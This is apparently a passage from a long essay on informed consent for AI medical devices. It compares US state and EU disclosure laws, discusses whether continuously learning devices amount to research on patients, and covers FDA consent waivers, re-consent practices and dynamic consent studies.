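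Rodriguez's analogies also become much stronger. A patient who expects a doctor's opinion is given a machine's output instead, and nobody is exercising independent judgement. Disclosure is unlikely to burden the clinic much, since someone has to explain to the patient what the machine is for and what to do about the result. Pruski noted that data protection law in Europe may already require explicit consent.

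An update to an autonomous device also affects patients more directly. When software assists a radiologist, the radiologist can compensate for a new weakness once aware of it. Suppose a new version of an autonomous eye-screening device has a higher alert threshold. Some people with early disease, whom the old version would have referred, now go home with a reassuring result and may not return for a year. A patient choosing between the device and an eye doctor would reasonably want to know how often the current version misses disease, and the rate from the trial that led to authorisation would be out of date. She would have little use for a list of technical changes, but the clinic could tell her the current rate in one sentence if the maker had measured it.

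### What the laws require

American states have done most of the legislating. By August 2025, state lawmakers had introduced more than 250 bills on AI in health care that year and enacted only a small fraction of them, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). The enacted laws cover different uses of AI, and most apply to conversations or therapy rather than diagnosis.

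Two Texas laws could apply to a scan. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they act within their licence, comply with other laws and review all records the AI creates. They must also disclose their use of AI to patients, but the legislature did not specify when or how, or what they must disclose. A Texas radiologist who used the software on the woman's scan would have to tell her, even if the radiologist had personally studied every image. Because practitioners must review the AI's records, they probably could not leave a diagnosis entirely to a machine.

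The other law, House Bill 149, took effect on 1 January 2026 and is now in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025). When AI is "used in relation to health care service or treatment", the provider must disclose this to the patient by the day the service is first provided, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language, but a link to a web page is enough. An earlier version of the bill, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, would have let providers put the disclosure in the waiver forms patients fill in on arrival.

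Lawyers and doctors disagree about which uses of AI House Bill 149 covers, because its drafters borrowed the required disclosure from a rule for government chatbots. That rule requires an agency to tell people that they are "interacting with an artificial intelligence system". *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* (Pierce, 2025), an article for the Texas Medical Association, describes the health provision as covering patients who interact with AI. *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, by the law firm AGG, reads it as potentially covering virtually any AI system connected with care. The broader reading fits the bill's words about health care better, but the narrower one fits the disclosure better, since the woman with the chest scan never interacted with the software. The disagreement matters less for diagnosis, because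 the older Texas law requires disclosure anyway.

Neither law would do much for a patient who later found out that nobody had told her about the AI. Under House Bill 149 she can complain to the state attorney general, who must give the provider 60 days to fix the violation before suing, but the law gives her no right to sue. Under S.B. 1188 the attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and more for a deliberate one. Licensing authorities can discipline a practitioner who breaks that law three or more times.

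California lawmakers took nearly the opposite approach to human checking. *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, covers clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each message must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The law has applied since 1 January 2025, according to Duane Morris' *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2024). Mondaq's *California Passes Law Regulating Generative AI Use in Healthcare* explains that the law covers newly created content but not predictions about existing data. Marks on a scan would therefore fall outside it. A California hospital could have a language model draft the woman's report without telling her, as long as the radiologist read and reviewed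 the draft. Texas lawmakers thought patients should be told about diagnostic AI even when a professional checks it, which is close to Rodriguez's position.

The strictest consent rule is for therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, requires therapists who record or transcribe sessions to get the client's written consent before using AI to help with tasks such as writing notes. They must first tell the client in writing that they will use AI and for what specific purpose. The client can withdraw consent later, and accepting general terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters does not count as consent. If an update gave a note-taking tool a new purpose, a therapist would have good reason to ask again, because the client had agreed to a specific one. The Act also bars AI from making therapeutic decisions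 by itself or conducting therapy with clients. Its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so the consent rule doesn't bind psychiatrists or radiologists.

Arizona's rule is the only one of these that refers to change. It applies to counsellors, social workers and other behavioural health professionals. The Arizona Board of Behavioral Health Examiners' *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) lists what they must cover when they obtain a client's written consent to treatment. From 1 January 2027, the list would include the extent to which their services involve AI. They must obtain consent again "when a change occurs in an element listed" if the change might affect the client's consent. The board's *Consent for Treatment* (2025), a one-page summary for professionals, already includes this requirement, which was not created for AI. The Arizona Administrative Register (2025)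 published the board's final notice in September 2025, and *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) confirms the 2027 date for the AI provision.

Even so, most updates would probably not require new consent in Arizona, because the listed item is the *extent* of AI use. If a counsellor's note-taking software began suggesting diagnoses, the extent would have changed, and many clients would care. If the same software became less accurate, the extent would be the same. Like Rodriguez's rule, the Arizona rule covers new roles for AI but not worse performance in an existing role.

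The EU's AI Act makes a distinction much like the one in the narrow reading of the Texas law. Since 2 August 2026, makers of AI systems that deal directly with people have had to ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* notes that this applies to patients. A patient who describes her symptoms to a chatbot must therefore know that it is AI, but the duty does not extend to software that a radiologist uses out of her sight. The Act also contains a duty to tell people when certain high-risk systems help to make decisions about them, and a right to an explanation of some of those decisions. Both apply to a list of uses, including sorting emergency patients by urgency, and a diagnostic device is not on that list merely because it is a medical device. In July 2026, lawmakers postponed the duty to tell people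 about high-risk systems, along with the Act's other requirements for such systems. In Italy, which requires disclosure whenever doctors use AI in care, the woman should have been told about the software.

| Law | Trigger | Timing | Notice or consent | Exceptions | Effect of an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas S.B. 1188 (September 2025) | Practitioner uses AI for diagnosis | Not specified | Notice | None stated | None |
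| Texas H.B. 149 (January 2026) | AI used in relation to health care | By the day of first service | Notice; a web link is enough | Later notice allowed in emergencies | None |
| California A.B. 3030 (January 2025) | Generative AI communicates clinical information to a patient | With each communication | Notice, with a way to reach a person | Licensed professional has reviewed the message | None, but the notice recurs |
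| Illinois therapy law (August 2025) | AI assists with recorded or transcribed therapy | Before use | Written notice and consent | Physicians, peer support, religious counselling | None stated; a new purpose may need new consent |
| Arizona rule (January 2027) | Behavioural health services involve AI | Before treatment | Notice, as part of consent to treatment | Oral consent allowed for telehealth | New consent if the extent of AI use changes in a way that might affect consent |
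| EU AI Act, direct interaction (August 2026) | Person interacts directly with AI | By the first interaction | Notice | AI use is obvious | None |

### What a general notice tells a patient

Suppose the woman lives in Texas. She first visits the hospital in January for a wrist X-ray, and the receptionist gives her a link to a page about AI. The hospital updates its chest-scan software in May, and she has her CT scan in June. It is unclear whether the scan counts as a new "service" under House Bill 149 or as part of the care that began in January. The answer would make little practical difference, because the hospital could send her the same link again.

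The page might resemble the model radiology notice in *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, by TMLT, an insurer of Texas doctors. The notice attributes the report's findings to the interpreting radiologist, then tells patients, "Your radiologist may use artificial intelligence (AI) software as a supportive tool". It says the software does not replace the radiologist, who remains responsible for reading the images, and that it meets federal privacy rules. It ends with contact details for questions.

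The woman would learn from this notice that the hospital owns AI software and that a doctor is responsible for her report. She would not learn whether anyone used the software on her own scan, because the notice contains the word "may". She also would not learn the product's name, how often it misses cancers, whether it performs less well for people like her, or that it had changed since January. Because the notice does not describe the software's performance, it would be as true in June as it was before the update, and a hospital could use it for ten years and through thirty versions of the software.

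Even a better notice would become less accurate as the device changed if patients saw it only once. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends telling patients about a system's purpose, its role beside the clinician, its important limitations, the possibility of error and the alternatives. An update may leave the purpose and role unchanged, but it is most likely to alter the limitations. A patient who read about them in January might be worse informed in June than one who had read nothing, because she would be relying on figures for a version the hospital no longer used.

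The general notice does have one use, which is to let patients ask about the software. Patients rarely ask about software they have never heard of, and Cohen pointed out that asking can strengthen a later legal claim if the doctor gives a misleading answer. Kenneth Iserson, an emergency medicine professor whom Kusterbeck interviewed for a medical news service, wants clinicians to make AI part of the ordinary consent conversation, where a patient could ask straight away. A patient given a web link has to read the page, realise that it concerns her and telephone the hospital before she can ask.

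Timing is the easier defect to fix. TMLT's sample form for AI note-taking has patients renew their consent every year, which raises the subject again, but a year could pass between an update and the next form. Patients could be told closer to the time AI is used, following California's practice of attaching a disclaimer to each message. For example, a radiology report could state that software marked the images, which version it was, and that the radiologist reviewed the marks. The hospital's computers could insert that line automatically.

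Few patients could interpret a version number, and the woman would see it only after her scan had been read, too late for her to refuse. It would be more useful to doctors and hospitals. A doctor who reviewed her scan later could look up what that version tended to miss, and if the maker withdrew the version, the hospital could search its reports for the patients concerned and call them back. If she phoned to ask whether the software had changed, the hospital could tell her, provided it had recorded what it installed and when.

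## The view that a device which keeps learning is doing research on its patients

A version number in the report would show which software read the woman's scan, but not what happened to the scan afterwards. If the software learns from the patients it examines, her images may change how it reads the next patient's. Sparrow, Hatherley, Oakley and Bain argued in the American Journal of Bioethics in 2024 that such learning is medical research and that patients like her are research subjects. On their view, an independent committee should review the learning, and she should normally be asked for written consent.

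Earlier writers mostly asked how a regulator could authorise a device that would later change, which they called the update problem. Sparrow and colleagues think regulators should first decide what kind of activity the device's learning is. They are writing about adaptive devices, not the locked ones that patients usually encounter today.

### Why learning might be research

Their main argument has four steps:

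- Developers who train a model on patients' data in the first place are doing research.
- A device that keeps learning in the clinic repeats the same process on new patients' data.
- This learning mainly serves future patients, not the patient whose data the device is using.
- Under the Belmont Report's definition, work with that aim is research, so the people whose data it uses are research subjects.

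The claim about initial training rests on a framework for research ethics by Melissa McCradden and colleagues. Practice at American hospitals partly supports it. *Replicating Current Procedural Terminology code assignment of rhinology operative notes* describes a study that trained software to assign billing codes to surgeons' notes on nose and sinus operations. Mount Sinai's institutional review board gave the study a quick form of review and waived consent.

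But committees do not always agree that such work has human subjects. *Estimation of prevalence of autoimmune diseases in the United States* describes a project that ran algorithms on health records from several medical centres. The University of Southern California's team developed the algorithms with its IRB's approval. The committee at Mass General Brigham decided that the project was not human-subject research because it used de-identified data, and the committees at the University of Iowa and the Medical College of Wisconsin also found that it was not. Under the Common Rule, which governs federally funded research, a human subject is a living person whom an investigator deals with directly to obtain information, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses (as summarised in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*). Training can therefore be research without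 legally involving human subjects.

If initial training counts as research, it is hard to deny that later learning does too, because both use the same calculation and the same kind of data. If anything, later learning needs closer attention, because it changes a device that doctors already rely on.

Sparrow and colleagues compare the device with one that does not learn, to show who benefits from the learning. In most cases the patient would benefit just as much from a device that made no further use of her data. A locked copy of the software would have read the woman's scan equally well, so any learning from it was for somebody else. The test is useful, but it also picks out activities that nobody calls research. When a radiology department counts its missed cancers every year, the count does not help the patients it has already examined. To separate a learning device from this kind of audit,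 Sparrow and colleagues also need to claim that the device produces general knowledge.

One objection to this view is that research tests a hypothesis, and nobody can say which hypothesis a neural network is testing when it adjusts itself. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, but reply that people who demand explainable AI already assume that these systems contain knowledge about the world, in a form that humans find hard to read. This shows that a model can hold knowledge, but not that its learning is research, because the Belmont Report defines research by what an activity is designed to do. Sparrow and colleagues would have a stronger argument if they pointed to the maker, who designed the device to become more accurate by learning from patients, rather than to hypotheses hidden inside the model.

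Whether the knowledge is general depends on the device. When Wu and colleagues retrained chest X-ray models for a new hospital, the models usually performed worse at the old one, so what a device learns at one hospital may not apply at others.

### The maker's incentives

Sparrow and colleagues also argue from the relationship between the patient and the maker. A doctor is supposed to put the patient first. The people who run the device's learning want a better model, and they enlist the patient in improving it although they have no part in her care. They also benefit from risks that others bear, because a device that learns from use improves as more people use it, and a better device attracts more users.

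A maker might therefore encourage doctors to use the device on patients who do not need it. The temptation would be greatest with patients who have a rare disease or come from a group with little data, because the model would learn most from their cases. The maker might also want to keep some patients away from a device that could help them, if their data would make the model worse.

This worry is fairly remote for the chest scan, because the woman's doctor presumably ordered it for a medical reason and the software examined images that already existed. The worry is more serious for a wearable monitor that a company promotes directly to patients. In both cases, it supports independent review more than it supports consent. A patient could hardly tell that someone had recommended a device to get her data, but a committee could ask the maker how it recruits users and who pays whom.

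### Risks and burdens

A maker could object that a regulator would permit only safe changes, so patients need no extra protection. Sparrow and colleagues reply that research needs oversight even when the risk is low, because researchers and doctors have different aims. They also deny that the risk is absent, and point out that regulators require plans for managing changes precisely because changes can go wrong. They list several ways in which continuous learning could harm or burden patients:

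- The device may learn a false association and give dangerous advice.
- Doctors may go on trusting it as they did when they first learned to use it, and so trust it too much or too little, even if it has only improved.
- Staff may have to collect and store more information about patients, which puts privacy at risk.
- Patients may need extra tests or visits, at their own expense in some cases, so that the device can find out whether it was right.

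There is some evidence of the danger to doctors' judgement. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which updates disrupted users' understanding of an AI system, and the joint performance of users and system suddenly dropped.

Sparrow and colleagues admit that the worry about extra tests is somewhat speculative, but it could arise in the chest scan example. The radiologist dismissed two spots the software had marked, but that opinion does not prove they were harmless. To learn from the case, the software would need data on how the spots looked a year later. If the woman's doctor saw no medical need for another scan, one done only to train the software would expose her to radiation and might reveal an unrelated abnormality that led to a biopsy.

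The harms on this list do not all affect the same people. Extra tests and loss of privacy affect the patients whose data the device learns from. A false association affects anyone the device examines afterwards, whether or not it learned from their data.

### Devices that learn for one patient

Sparrow and colleagues make an exception for a device that learns only to serve its user. An implant might learn to predict one patient's epileptic seizures or dangerous heart rhythms, and get better at this over her lifetime. Because this learning serves her interests and isn't meant to produce general knowledge, they would treat it as clinical practice, or perhaps as quality improvement.

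The exception ends as soon as anyone uses the results to improve devices for other people. It therefore does not cover federated learning, in which devices share the results of their training, even if the patient still benefits from what her implant learns.

Federated learning clearly counts as research under Sparrow and colleagues' ethical distinction, but it may fall outside the legal definition of research with human subjects. A maker that received only the results of training, and never a patient's record, could argue that it had obtained no identifiable information and so had no human subjects under the Common Rule. Although federated learning protects privacy best, it could therefore also make it easiest to avoid asking for consent.

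Shared learning raises a harder problem if it is research. It stops copies of a device from drifting apart, as Hatherley and Sparrow noted, but a single model may suit the largest group of patients best, or suit no group well. Some people would then contribute data to an update that made the device worse for patients like themselves. Modern research ethics does not require that every subject benefit, but Sparrow and colleagues think it very hard to justify asking people to take on risks and burdens when the likely result is worse treatment for themselves or people like them. They regard this as using people merely as means. If they are right, an ethics committee might have to reject some shared learning even when it improved the average result.

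### Three other labels

Hospitals and makers would save time and money if they could file continuous learning under some other heading, and Sparrow and colleagues consider three.

In a learning healthcare system, gathering knowledge is part of ordinary care. Ruth Faden and other bioethicists who favour this would match oversight to the risks and benefits of each activity instead of first asking whether it is research or practice. Sparrow and colleagues answer that many adaptive devices learn to benefit other patients, and that some writers want research-style protocols even for learning activities, at least when these burden patients. They add that patients still need protection from exploitation when the people learning from them are not the people caring for them. These replies show that calling this work part of a learning healthcare system would not remove the need for oversight, but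 Faden could agree. Her proposal would sensibly allow light review of software that only reuses scans and strict review of a device that requires extra tests. Sparrow and colleagues find it more defensible than a plain exemption for AI.

Calling the use of such a device research would not settle much in the United States, because the rules still depend on the older distinction between research and care. *Blurred Lines* (2019) criticises federal officials for taking more than five years to revise the Common Rule and doing little to accommodate learning healthcare.

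Continuous learning might also be classed as quality improvement, which hospitals can often do without research review. Bickel and Davis's guide for palliative care staff, *Research or Quality Improvement?*, describes quality improvement as systematic, data-guided work meant to bring immediate improvements in a particular setting. They warn that such a project may still be research. Sparrow and colleagues argue that continuous learning is riskier than ordinary quality improvement and that its results spread further. They concede that the label is more plausible when a device learns from one hospital's patients to improve care at that hospital, but they still resist it because the learning carries some risk and changes the relationship between patients and those treating them.

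The view that a device which keeps learning is doing research is weakest when the knowledge gained is local. A department that adjusts its alert threshold after reviewing a year of its own scans is improving quality by any ordinary standard, and it is not obvious why the same adjustment should count as research when software makes it. The risk may well be greater with software, which can change in ways that nobody notices. That is a reason to supervise the software closely, but it does not make the knowledge general.

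Surgical innovation is the least promising of the three. Surgeons who try a new technique often work outside the research rules, on the grounds that they are seeking the best result for the patient being treated. Formal trials of surgery are also difficult, because operations are hard to standardise, patients may be few, and a control group might need sham operations. These arguments do not help the maker of a learning device. A patient usually gains nothing when the device learns from her scan, and researchers can test software without sham operations.

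### What hospitals would have to do

If continuous learning is research, an IRB must review it. The Belmont commissioners' general rule was that an activity with any element of research should go to review. Sparrow and colleagues also see a strong case for written consent. They recognise that this would be expensive, especially for diagnostic devices, because hospitals often use these without a formal consent procedure. They also recognise that it might make some devices impractical.

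Sparrow and colleagues would let an IRB reduce the work of obtaining consent in three ways, depending on the risk. It could waive consent, accept oral consent, or treat consent to the device's use as consent to its learning. The third option would be little use for the chest scan, since nobody asked the woman to consent to the software. They think IRBs should decide case by case until there is much more experience with adaptive devices.

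They also suggest a compromise. Makers could let a limited number of devices learn, treat that learning as research with full protection for the patients involved, and then pass the results on to all other devices. Patients elsewhere would get some of the benefit without becoming research subjects.

### The FDA's waiver rule

Until recently the FDA's regulations allowed research without consent only in narrow circumstances, such as life-threatening emergencies and certain military operations. The Common Rule had let IRBs waive consent for low-risk studies since 1991. After Congress changed the law in 2016, the FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) brought the agency's rules into line from January 2024. An IRB may now waive consent, or leave out parts of it, if it finds and documents five things, which the eCFR sets out:

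- the study involves no more than minimal risk
- the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver
- if they use identifiable information or tissue, they could not practicably manage with an unidentifiable form
- the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare
- where appropriate, the subjects will get further information afterwards

Minimal risk means that the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than in daily life or a routine examination. Whether a learning device meets this standard depends largely on which risks the IRB counts. Storing a scan and training on it probably qualifies if the hospital protects the data. Being examined by software that may have recently learned something false is harder to classify as minimal risk, because a missed cancer is not an everyday harm. The IRB would have to assess how much risk the learning adds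 to that of a locked device. Sparrow and colleagues themselves say this added risk may be significant, so their argument is strongest for the devices least likely to qualify for a waiver.

The practicability condition is also demanding. If researchers can do sound work with only the people who agree, the FDA expects them to do so, and an investigator's reluctance to ask does not justify a waiver. A hospital that sees every patient in person could ask for consent, but it might still qualify if asking would make the results less reliable. For example, if older patients refused more often than younger ones, a model trained only on those who agreed might read older patients' scans less accurately. The agency accepts this kind of bias as a reason for a waiver.

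When judging patients' rights and welfare, an IRB may consider whether patients in general would object. One commenter on the draft rule cited research suggesting that many people would not want to be in a study that had waived their consent. The agency agreed that this matters but refused to make IRBs establish that most patients would consent, because it thought this would burden and delay useful studies. It also refused to require notice to patients in every study. An IRB could still require notice, so that patients learned afterwards that the software had trained on their scans.

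Supporters of the rule hoped it would help learning health systems, and opponents wanted such systems excluded. The FDA did not exclude them and left the decision on each study to the IRB.

A maker needs a waiver only if the consent rules apply. The FDA's rules cover clinical investigations that it regulates and those that support applications for research or marketing permits, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2000). If a company sells an authorised device that learns within limits the agency has already approved, it is not applying for anything and could plausibly say that the learning is not a clinical investigation. If no federal money is involved, the Common Rule may not apply either. Sparrow and colleagues may be right that the patients are research subjects in the moral sense, but the patients might have no legal right to consent for an IRB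 to waive.

### The replies

The journal published a group of short replies in October 2024. The replies listed on ELSIhub, an online research portal, include one whose title says adaptive machine learning is not research, and another that rejects the label of "perpetual research" but calls for new regulation. Andreas Kuersten's reply is about evaluating these systems prudently, and *Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine* (2024) is about the period after authorisation. Binkley, Meda and de Lara (2024), in *Discerning the Nature of MAMLS* (medical adaptive machine learning systems), ask whether the systems are research, quality improvement or both.

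A device that keeps learning could reasonably be described as doing both care and research, since a hospital may improve its own care while the maker gathers knowledge to sell elsewhere. That description would largely accept the argument made by Sparrow and colleagues, because the Belmont rule requires review of any activity that includes an element of research.

The argument that a device's learning is not research at all is persuasive for software that adapts to one hospital and shares nothing. It is much less persuasive for a device that collects results from hundreds of hospitals to build a better product, which looks like research even if it isn't called that.

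"Perpetual" research would be difficult to oversee in practice. A trial has a plan and an end, after which its investigators report what they found, but a device could learn for ten years without producing a result that anyone would write up. An IRB would have to keep reviewing a study that never finished. If each hospital's IRB reviewed only its own copy of the device, they might all miss a fault that appeared in every copy.

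*Adaptive Machine Learning as Research* (2024) has the subtitle "Does the Cure Fit the Disease?", a good question to ask about consent. Suppose a hospital tells the woman that its software learns from patients, and she refuses consent. The hospital can keep her scan out of the training data, but unless it also keeps a locked version of the software for people who refuse, software changed by other patients' data will still read her scan. Her refusal protects her privacy and spares her extra tests, but it does not protect her from a false association that the software learned from someone else. Under the research rules, that protection could come from the committee, which can insist on testing before a change takes effect or stop the learning.

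*How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine* (Mitchell, 2024) reports a different proposal from Anthony Weiss, chief medical officer at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Weiss finds the present approach to regulating medical AI inadequate and wants supervision modelled on the way senior physicians oversee trainees.

The comparison also challenges the argument that learning from patients is research. A trainee learns from every patient, which mainly benefits later patients, and the current patient would do as well with a doctor who learned nothing from her. Yet nobody concludes that the trainee is doing research. Sparrow and colleagues could answer that a trainee's first task is to care for the patient, and that no company copies what the trainee has learned to a thousand hospitals. The difference is real, but it depends on scale and commercial interest, so again it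 doesn't apply to a device that learns at one hospital for that hospital's own use.

Supervision works for trainees because the senior doctor can question them and gradually give them more freedom. A radiologist can check the device's marks but cannot ask why it has started ignoring a certain kind of spot. Supervising the device would therefore mean testing it regularly on cases with known answers, which is a job for the department or the maker rather than for a doctor during a clinic.

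### Locked devices that the maker retrains

European rules already give makers a reason to lock their models, as *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* points out. Requiring IRB approval and consent for continuous learning would give them another. Instead of letting a device learn continuously, a maker can collect scans from hospitals, retrain the model at its own offices and release a new locked version under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* counts both methods as adaptive AI, but distinguishes learning in near real time from periodic retraining released under controlled governance.

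Most of Sparrow and colleagues' reasoning also applies to this retraining. If the first training was research, so is the second, wherever it happens. The maker is again working for future patients and profits from having more data. A regulator's approval of the plan does not change the purpose of the work. On this argument, the patients whose scans go into the new training set should count as research subjects, and an IRB should review the use of their data, though it might well waive consent or find that using de-identified scans involves no human subjects.

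The argument is much weaker for patients who are only examined with a device after it has learned. In an adaptive device, use and learning happen together, so the patient in the scanner is also a source of data, whereas in a locked device they are separate. The woman's hospital used a finished product to look for disease in her lungs, and if nobody kept her scan for training, she took part in no research. Sparrow and colleagues' compromise implies the same, since it would pass on what a few devices had learned to many others without making the patients who benefit into research subjects. The argument could therefore give a patient whose scan helped to train the new version a claim to be asked for consent, but it would give the woman who had to rely on that version no claim even to be told about it.

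The FDA's consent rules may not cover retraining that stays within the PCCP, because the maker files no application for it. Those rules, including the waiver, would apply to a clinical study done to support a submission for a change outside the plan.

The way a maker releases an update could also turn using it into research. Suppose the maker sent the new version to half of its hospitals, left the old one in the rest, and compared the results to see which version missed fewer cancers. The woman would then be part of an experiment, even though the software that read her scan was locked.

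## The view that consent should be renewed as the device changes

If the woman with the chest scan had joined a trial of the software, someone would have had to decide what to tell her when the maker changed it. Researchers already have rules and habits for this. Applied to ordinary care, this approach would mean that consent to one version of a device does not automatically cover a later version that behaves differently, so the clinic should ask again.

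### What research participants hear when a study changes

Under the Common Rule, researchers must, where appropriate, promise participants at enrolment to pass on significant new findings that may affect their willingness to continue. The FDA has the same clause for the trials it regulates. *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Research Subjects* (2020), by SACHRP, a committee that advised the US health secretary on research ethics, points out that the term "re-consent" appears in neither set of rules. SACHRP used it only for repeating the whole consent process with a replacement form. Researchers can also tell participants about a change in a short addendum, a letter or a conversation, and the committee wanted ethics review boards (IRBs) to choose the least burdensome method.

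The researchers usually propose a plan, but the IRB has the final say and can make it stricter or lighter, according to NIH's *Communicating New Information to Currently Enrolled Research Subjects* (2026), a tip sheet for committee members. The IRB considers whether a reasonable person would find the information important, which is close to the test in *Canterbury*. Examples from HHS, the US health department, of changes that researchers should disclose include:

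- a new risk, or a known risk that proves more frequent or more severe
- a smaller expected benefit
- extra burden or discomfort
- a new alternative treatment
- an unexpected problem such as a data breach

Participants need not hear that the study will enrol more people, or that it has raised its upper age limit for newcomers.

How researchers should tell participants about a change depends on its size and the stage of the study. In a table that HHS published with the committee's advice, a minor change calls for a conversation and a note in the study record. Participants still receiving the treatment should normally sign an information sheet if a change might affect their willingness to take part. A major change while the study is still recruiting calls for a full new consent form. International guidelines from CIOMS, a council of medical science organisations, are stricter and require researchers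 to renew consent whenever a study changes substantively. Nobody knows how consistently IRBs apply any of this because, as SACHRP admitted, data are lacking.

A study participant who objects to a change to the device can leave without penalty. Under FDA guidance, the data already collected about her stay in the study, and the investigator should ask whether she will allow further follow-up. If stopping suddenly could harm her, the researchers must explain how to stop safely. Her refusal has a clear effect because she then returns to ordinary care. A patient outside a study may have no such alternative, because the updated device is part of ordinary care.

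### Dynamic consent

Scientists who store blood and DNA for decades cannot describe every future study to donors, so many ask for broad consent to research that an ethics committee approves. *Dynamic consent* instead proposes an online interface through which people can agree to new projects or change earlier choices at any time. A similar system could in principle notify patients of device updates and record their decisions.

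Three papers report how people use such systems. *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) covers a consent website offered to people in an Australian study of genetic heart disease. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar portal in Mackenzie's Mission, a national project that tested couples for serious genetic conditions they might pass on. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) describes a population study in northern Italy that has used dynamic consent since 2011. All three teams had helped to build or run the systems they reported on, and the Italian team did not attempt a formal evaluation.

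| | CTRL | Mackenzie's Mission | CHRIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the study | About 600 | 18,212 | 13,393 |
| People who made detailed choices or registered to do so | 15.5% of those invited at enrolment, 11.8% of those emailed later | 23.5% | Everyone, as a condition of joining |
| People who later changed a choice | None in up to 28 months | 6.7% of portal users who had made choices | 22 people in up to seven years |

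Even the 6.7 per cent overstates how often people reconsidered, because they made most of their changes within an hour of their first answer, probably before logging out. They may have reconsidered so rarely because they were content with their choices or because they had forgotten the website existed.

The way Mackenzie's Mission asked people to make detailed choices made a large difference to how many did so. Most people had to open an optional page, and only about 23 per cent of them did. When the page was part of signing up, 87 per cent of a small group answered, and all 132 people who went through the form with a member of staff made choices. Later events also prompted people to change their answers. Forty-two did so within a week of getting their test results, and 43 did so after an email warned that their choices would soon become final.

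Routine notices had less effect. Nearly two-thirds of the people who registered for CTRL asked for a message whenever the project shared their data. The project sent such messages to 50 of them, and none logged back in. This suggests that few patients would act on a routine message about an update. It isn't an argument against notice, since the recipients may still have been glad to know.

Critics worry about consent fatigue. *A GDPR-Compliant Dynamic Consent Mobile Application* warns that people who receive too many requests may stop paying attention and give "superficial consent". Haas and colleagues saw no fatigue. More than 90 per cent of those who registered answered every question, and nobody asked for less contact. But only five people had received at least two data-sharing messages, so the study was a weak test of fatigue. Mascalzoni and colleagues call the worry a misconception and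 say that their study lets people choose how it contacts them.

*Ethical and social reflections on the proposed European Health Data Space* reports that dynamic consent did not cause the feared high drop-out in a biobank where two of its authors had used it. However, a working group on brain organoids, tissue grown from donors' cells, concluded in *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research* that the evidence of benefit was too limited to recommend dynamic consent widely, and worried about the cost. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* questions whether dynamic consent gives people as much control as asking them about each study.

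These results apply only partly to devices. The participants were deciding who could use their data, and they might think harder about the risk of a missed cancer. A biobank can also leave out one person's sample without affecting anyone else, but a hospital that runs one version of its software for everybody would need a separate arrangement for each patient who refused an update.

### The patient who returns and the patient who moves

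Hatherley and Sparrow describe two patients for whom one-off consent to an adaptive device may not be enough. One returns to the same clinic after some time, and her treatment may differ slightly or greatly from what she had before. The other moves to a hospital that uses its own copy of the same device. If the copies have learned from different patients, she may face different risks there, even though the product has the same name. Each patient needs to know about the particular copy used in her care, because general information about the product would not prepare her for these differences.

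They acknowledge that the maker may not always be able to supply this. Testing every copy would be expensive, and update opacity could prevent anyone from explaining why the new version treats a case differently. A clinic could still tell a patient that the device had changed and that nobody yet knew its current error rate, and some patients would consider that a good reason to wait.

A patient who moves to a new hospital also gets different surgeons, with different complication rates. Most American courts do not require doctors to disclose their experience. If she must be told how the two hospitals' copies of a device differ, it is hard to explain why she need not be told how their surgeons differ.

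Hatherley and Sparrow's two examples, robotic surgery and hypothetical AI-guided radiotherapy, both concern treatment. They concede that a device that only helps a clinician decide is unlikely to affect informed consent, because clinicians are not normally expected to tell patients which technologies informed their advice. On this account, nobody had to ask the woman with the chest scan about her hospital's software, before or after the update.

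The concession rests on custom, which can change. Texas, for example, already requires practitioners to disclose their use of diagnostic AI. The concession does not clearly cover a device that diagnoses without a clinician, since such a device is not advising anyone. A returning patient may also need to know about an update for medical reasons. If the software marks a spot on her lung that it did not mark last year, her doctor needs to know whether the lung or the software has changed.

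### Three kinds of exposure

The possible meaning of renewed consent for a patient depends on how often she relies on the device. The woman with the chest scan relied on it once. She had given no earlier consent that could be renewed, and an update before her visit mattered to her only if it affected the accuracy of the version used that day. An update after her visit could be a reason to read her scan again, but she could no longer accept or refuse the original reading.

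If she had been asked and had refused the new version, the hospital might not have had the old one. Keeping both is technically possible, since Fibresolve already includes both of its versions. But the maker would have to go on supporting the old version, and radiologists would have to remember two sets of weaknesses. A reading without the software would be easier to arrange if the software only adds marks to the images.

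Suppose another woman has a mammogram every year. The screening programme could use her invitation letter to tell her what has changed. *Expanding the boundaries of previously obtained informed consent in research*, a study of participants in a breast-screening project, suggests a process for research data that the programme could adapt. People would give broad consent once, then receive an email each time researchers used their data, with a link for opting out. According to the paper, there was no known case of anyone trying this. The screening letter could explain how the software update affects missed cancers and false alarms, and offer a reading without the software.

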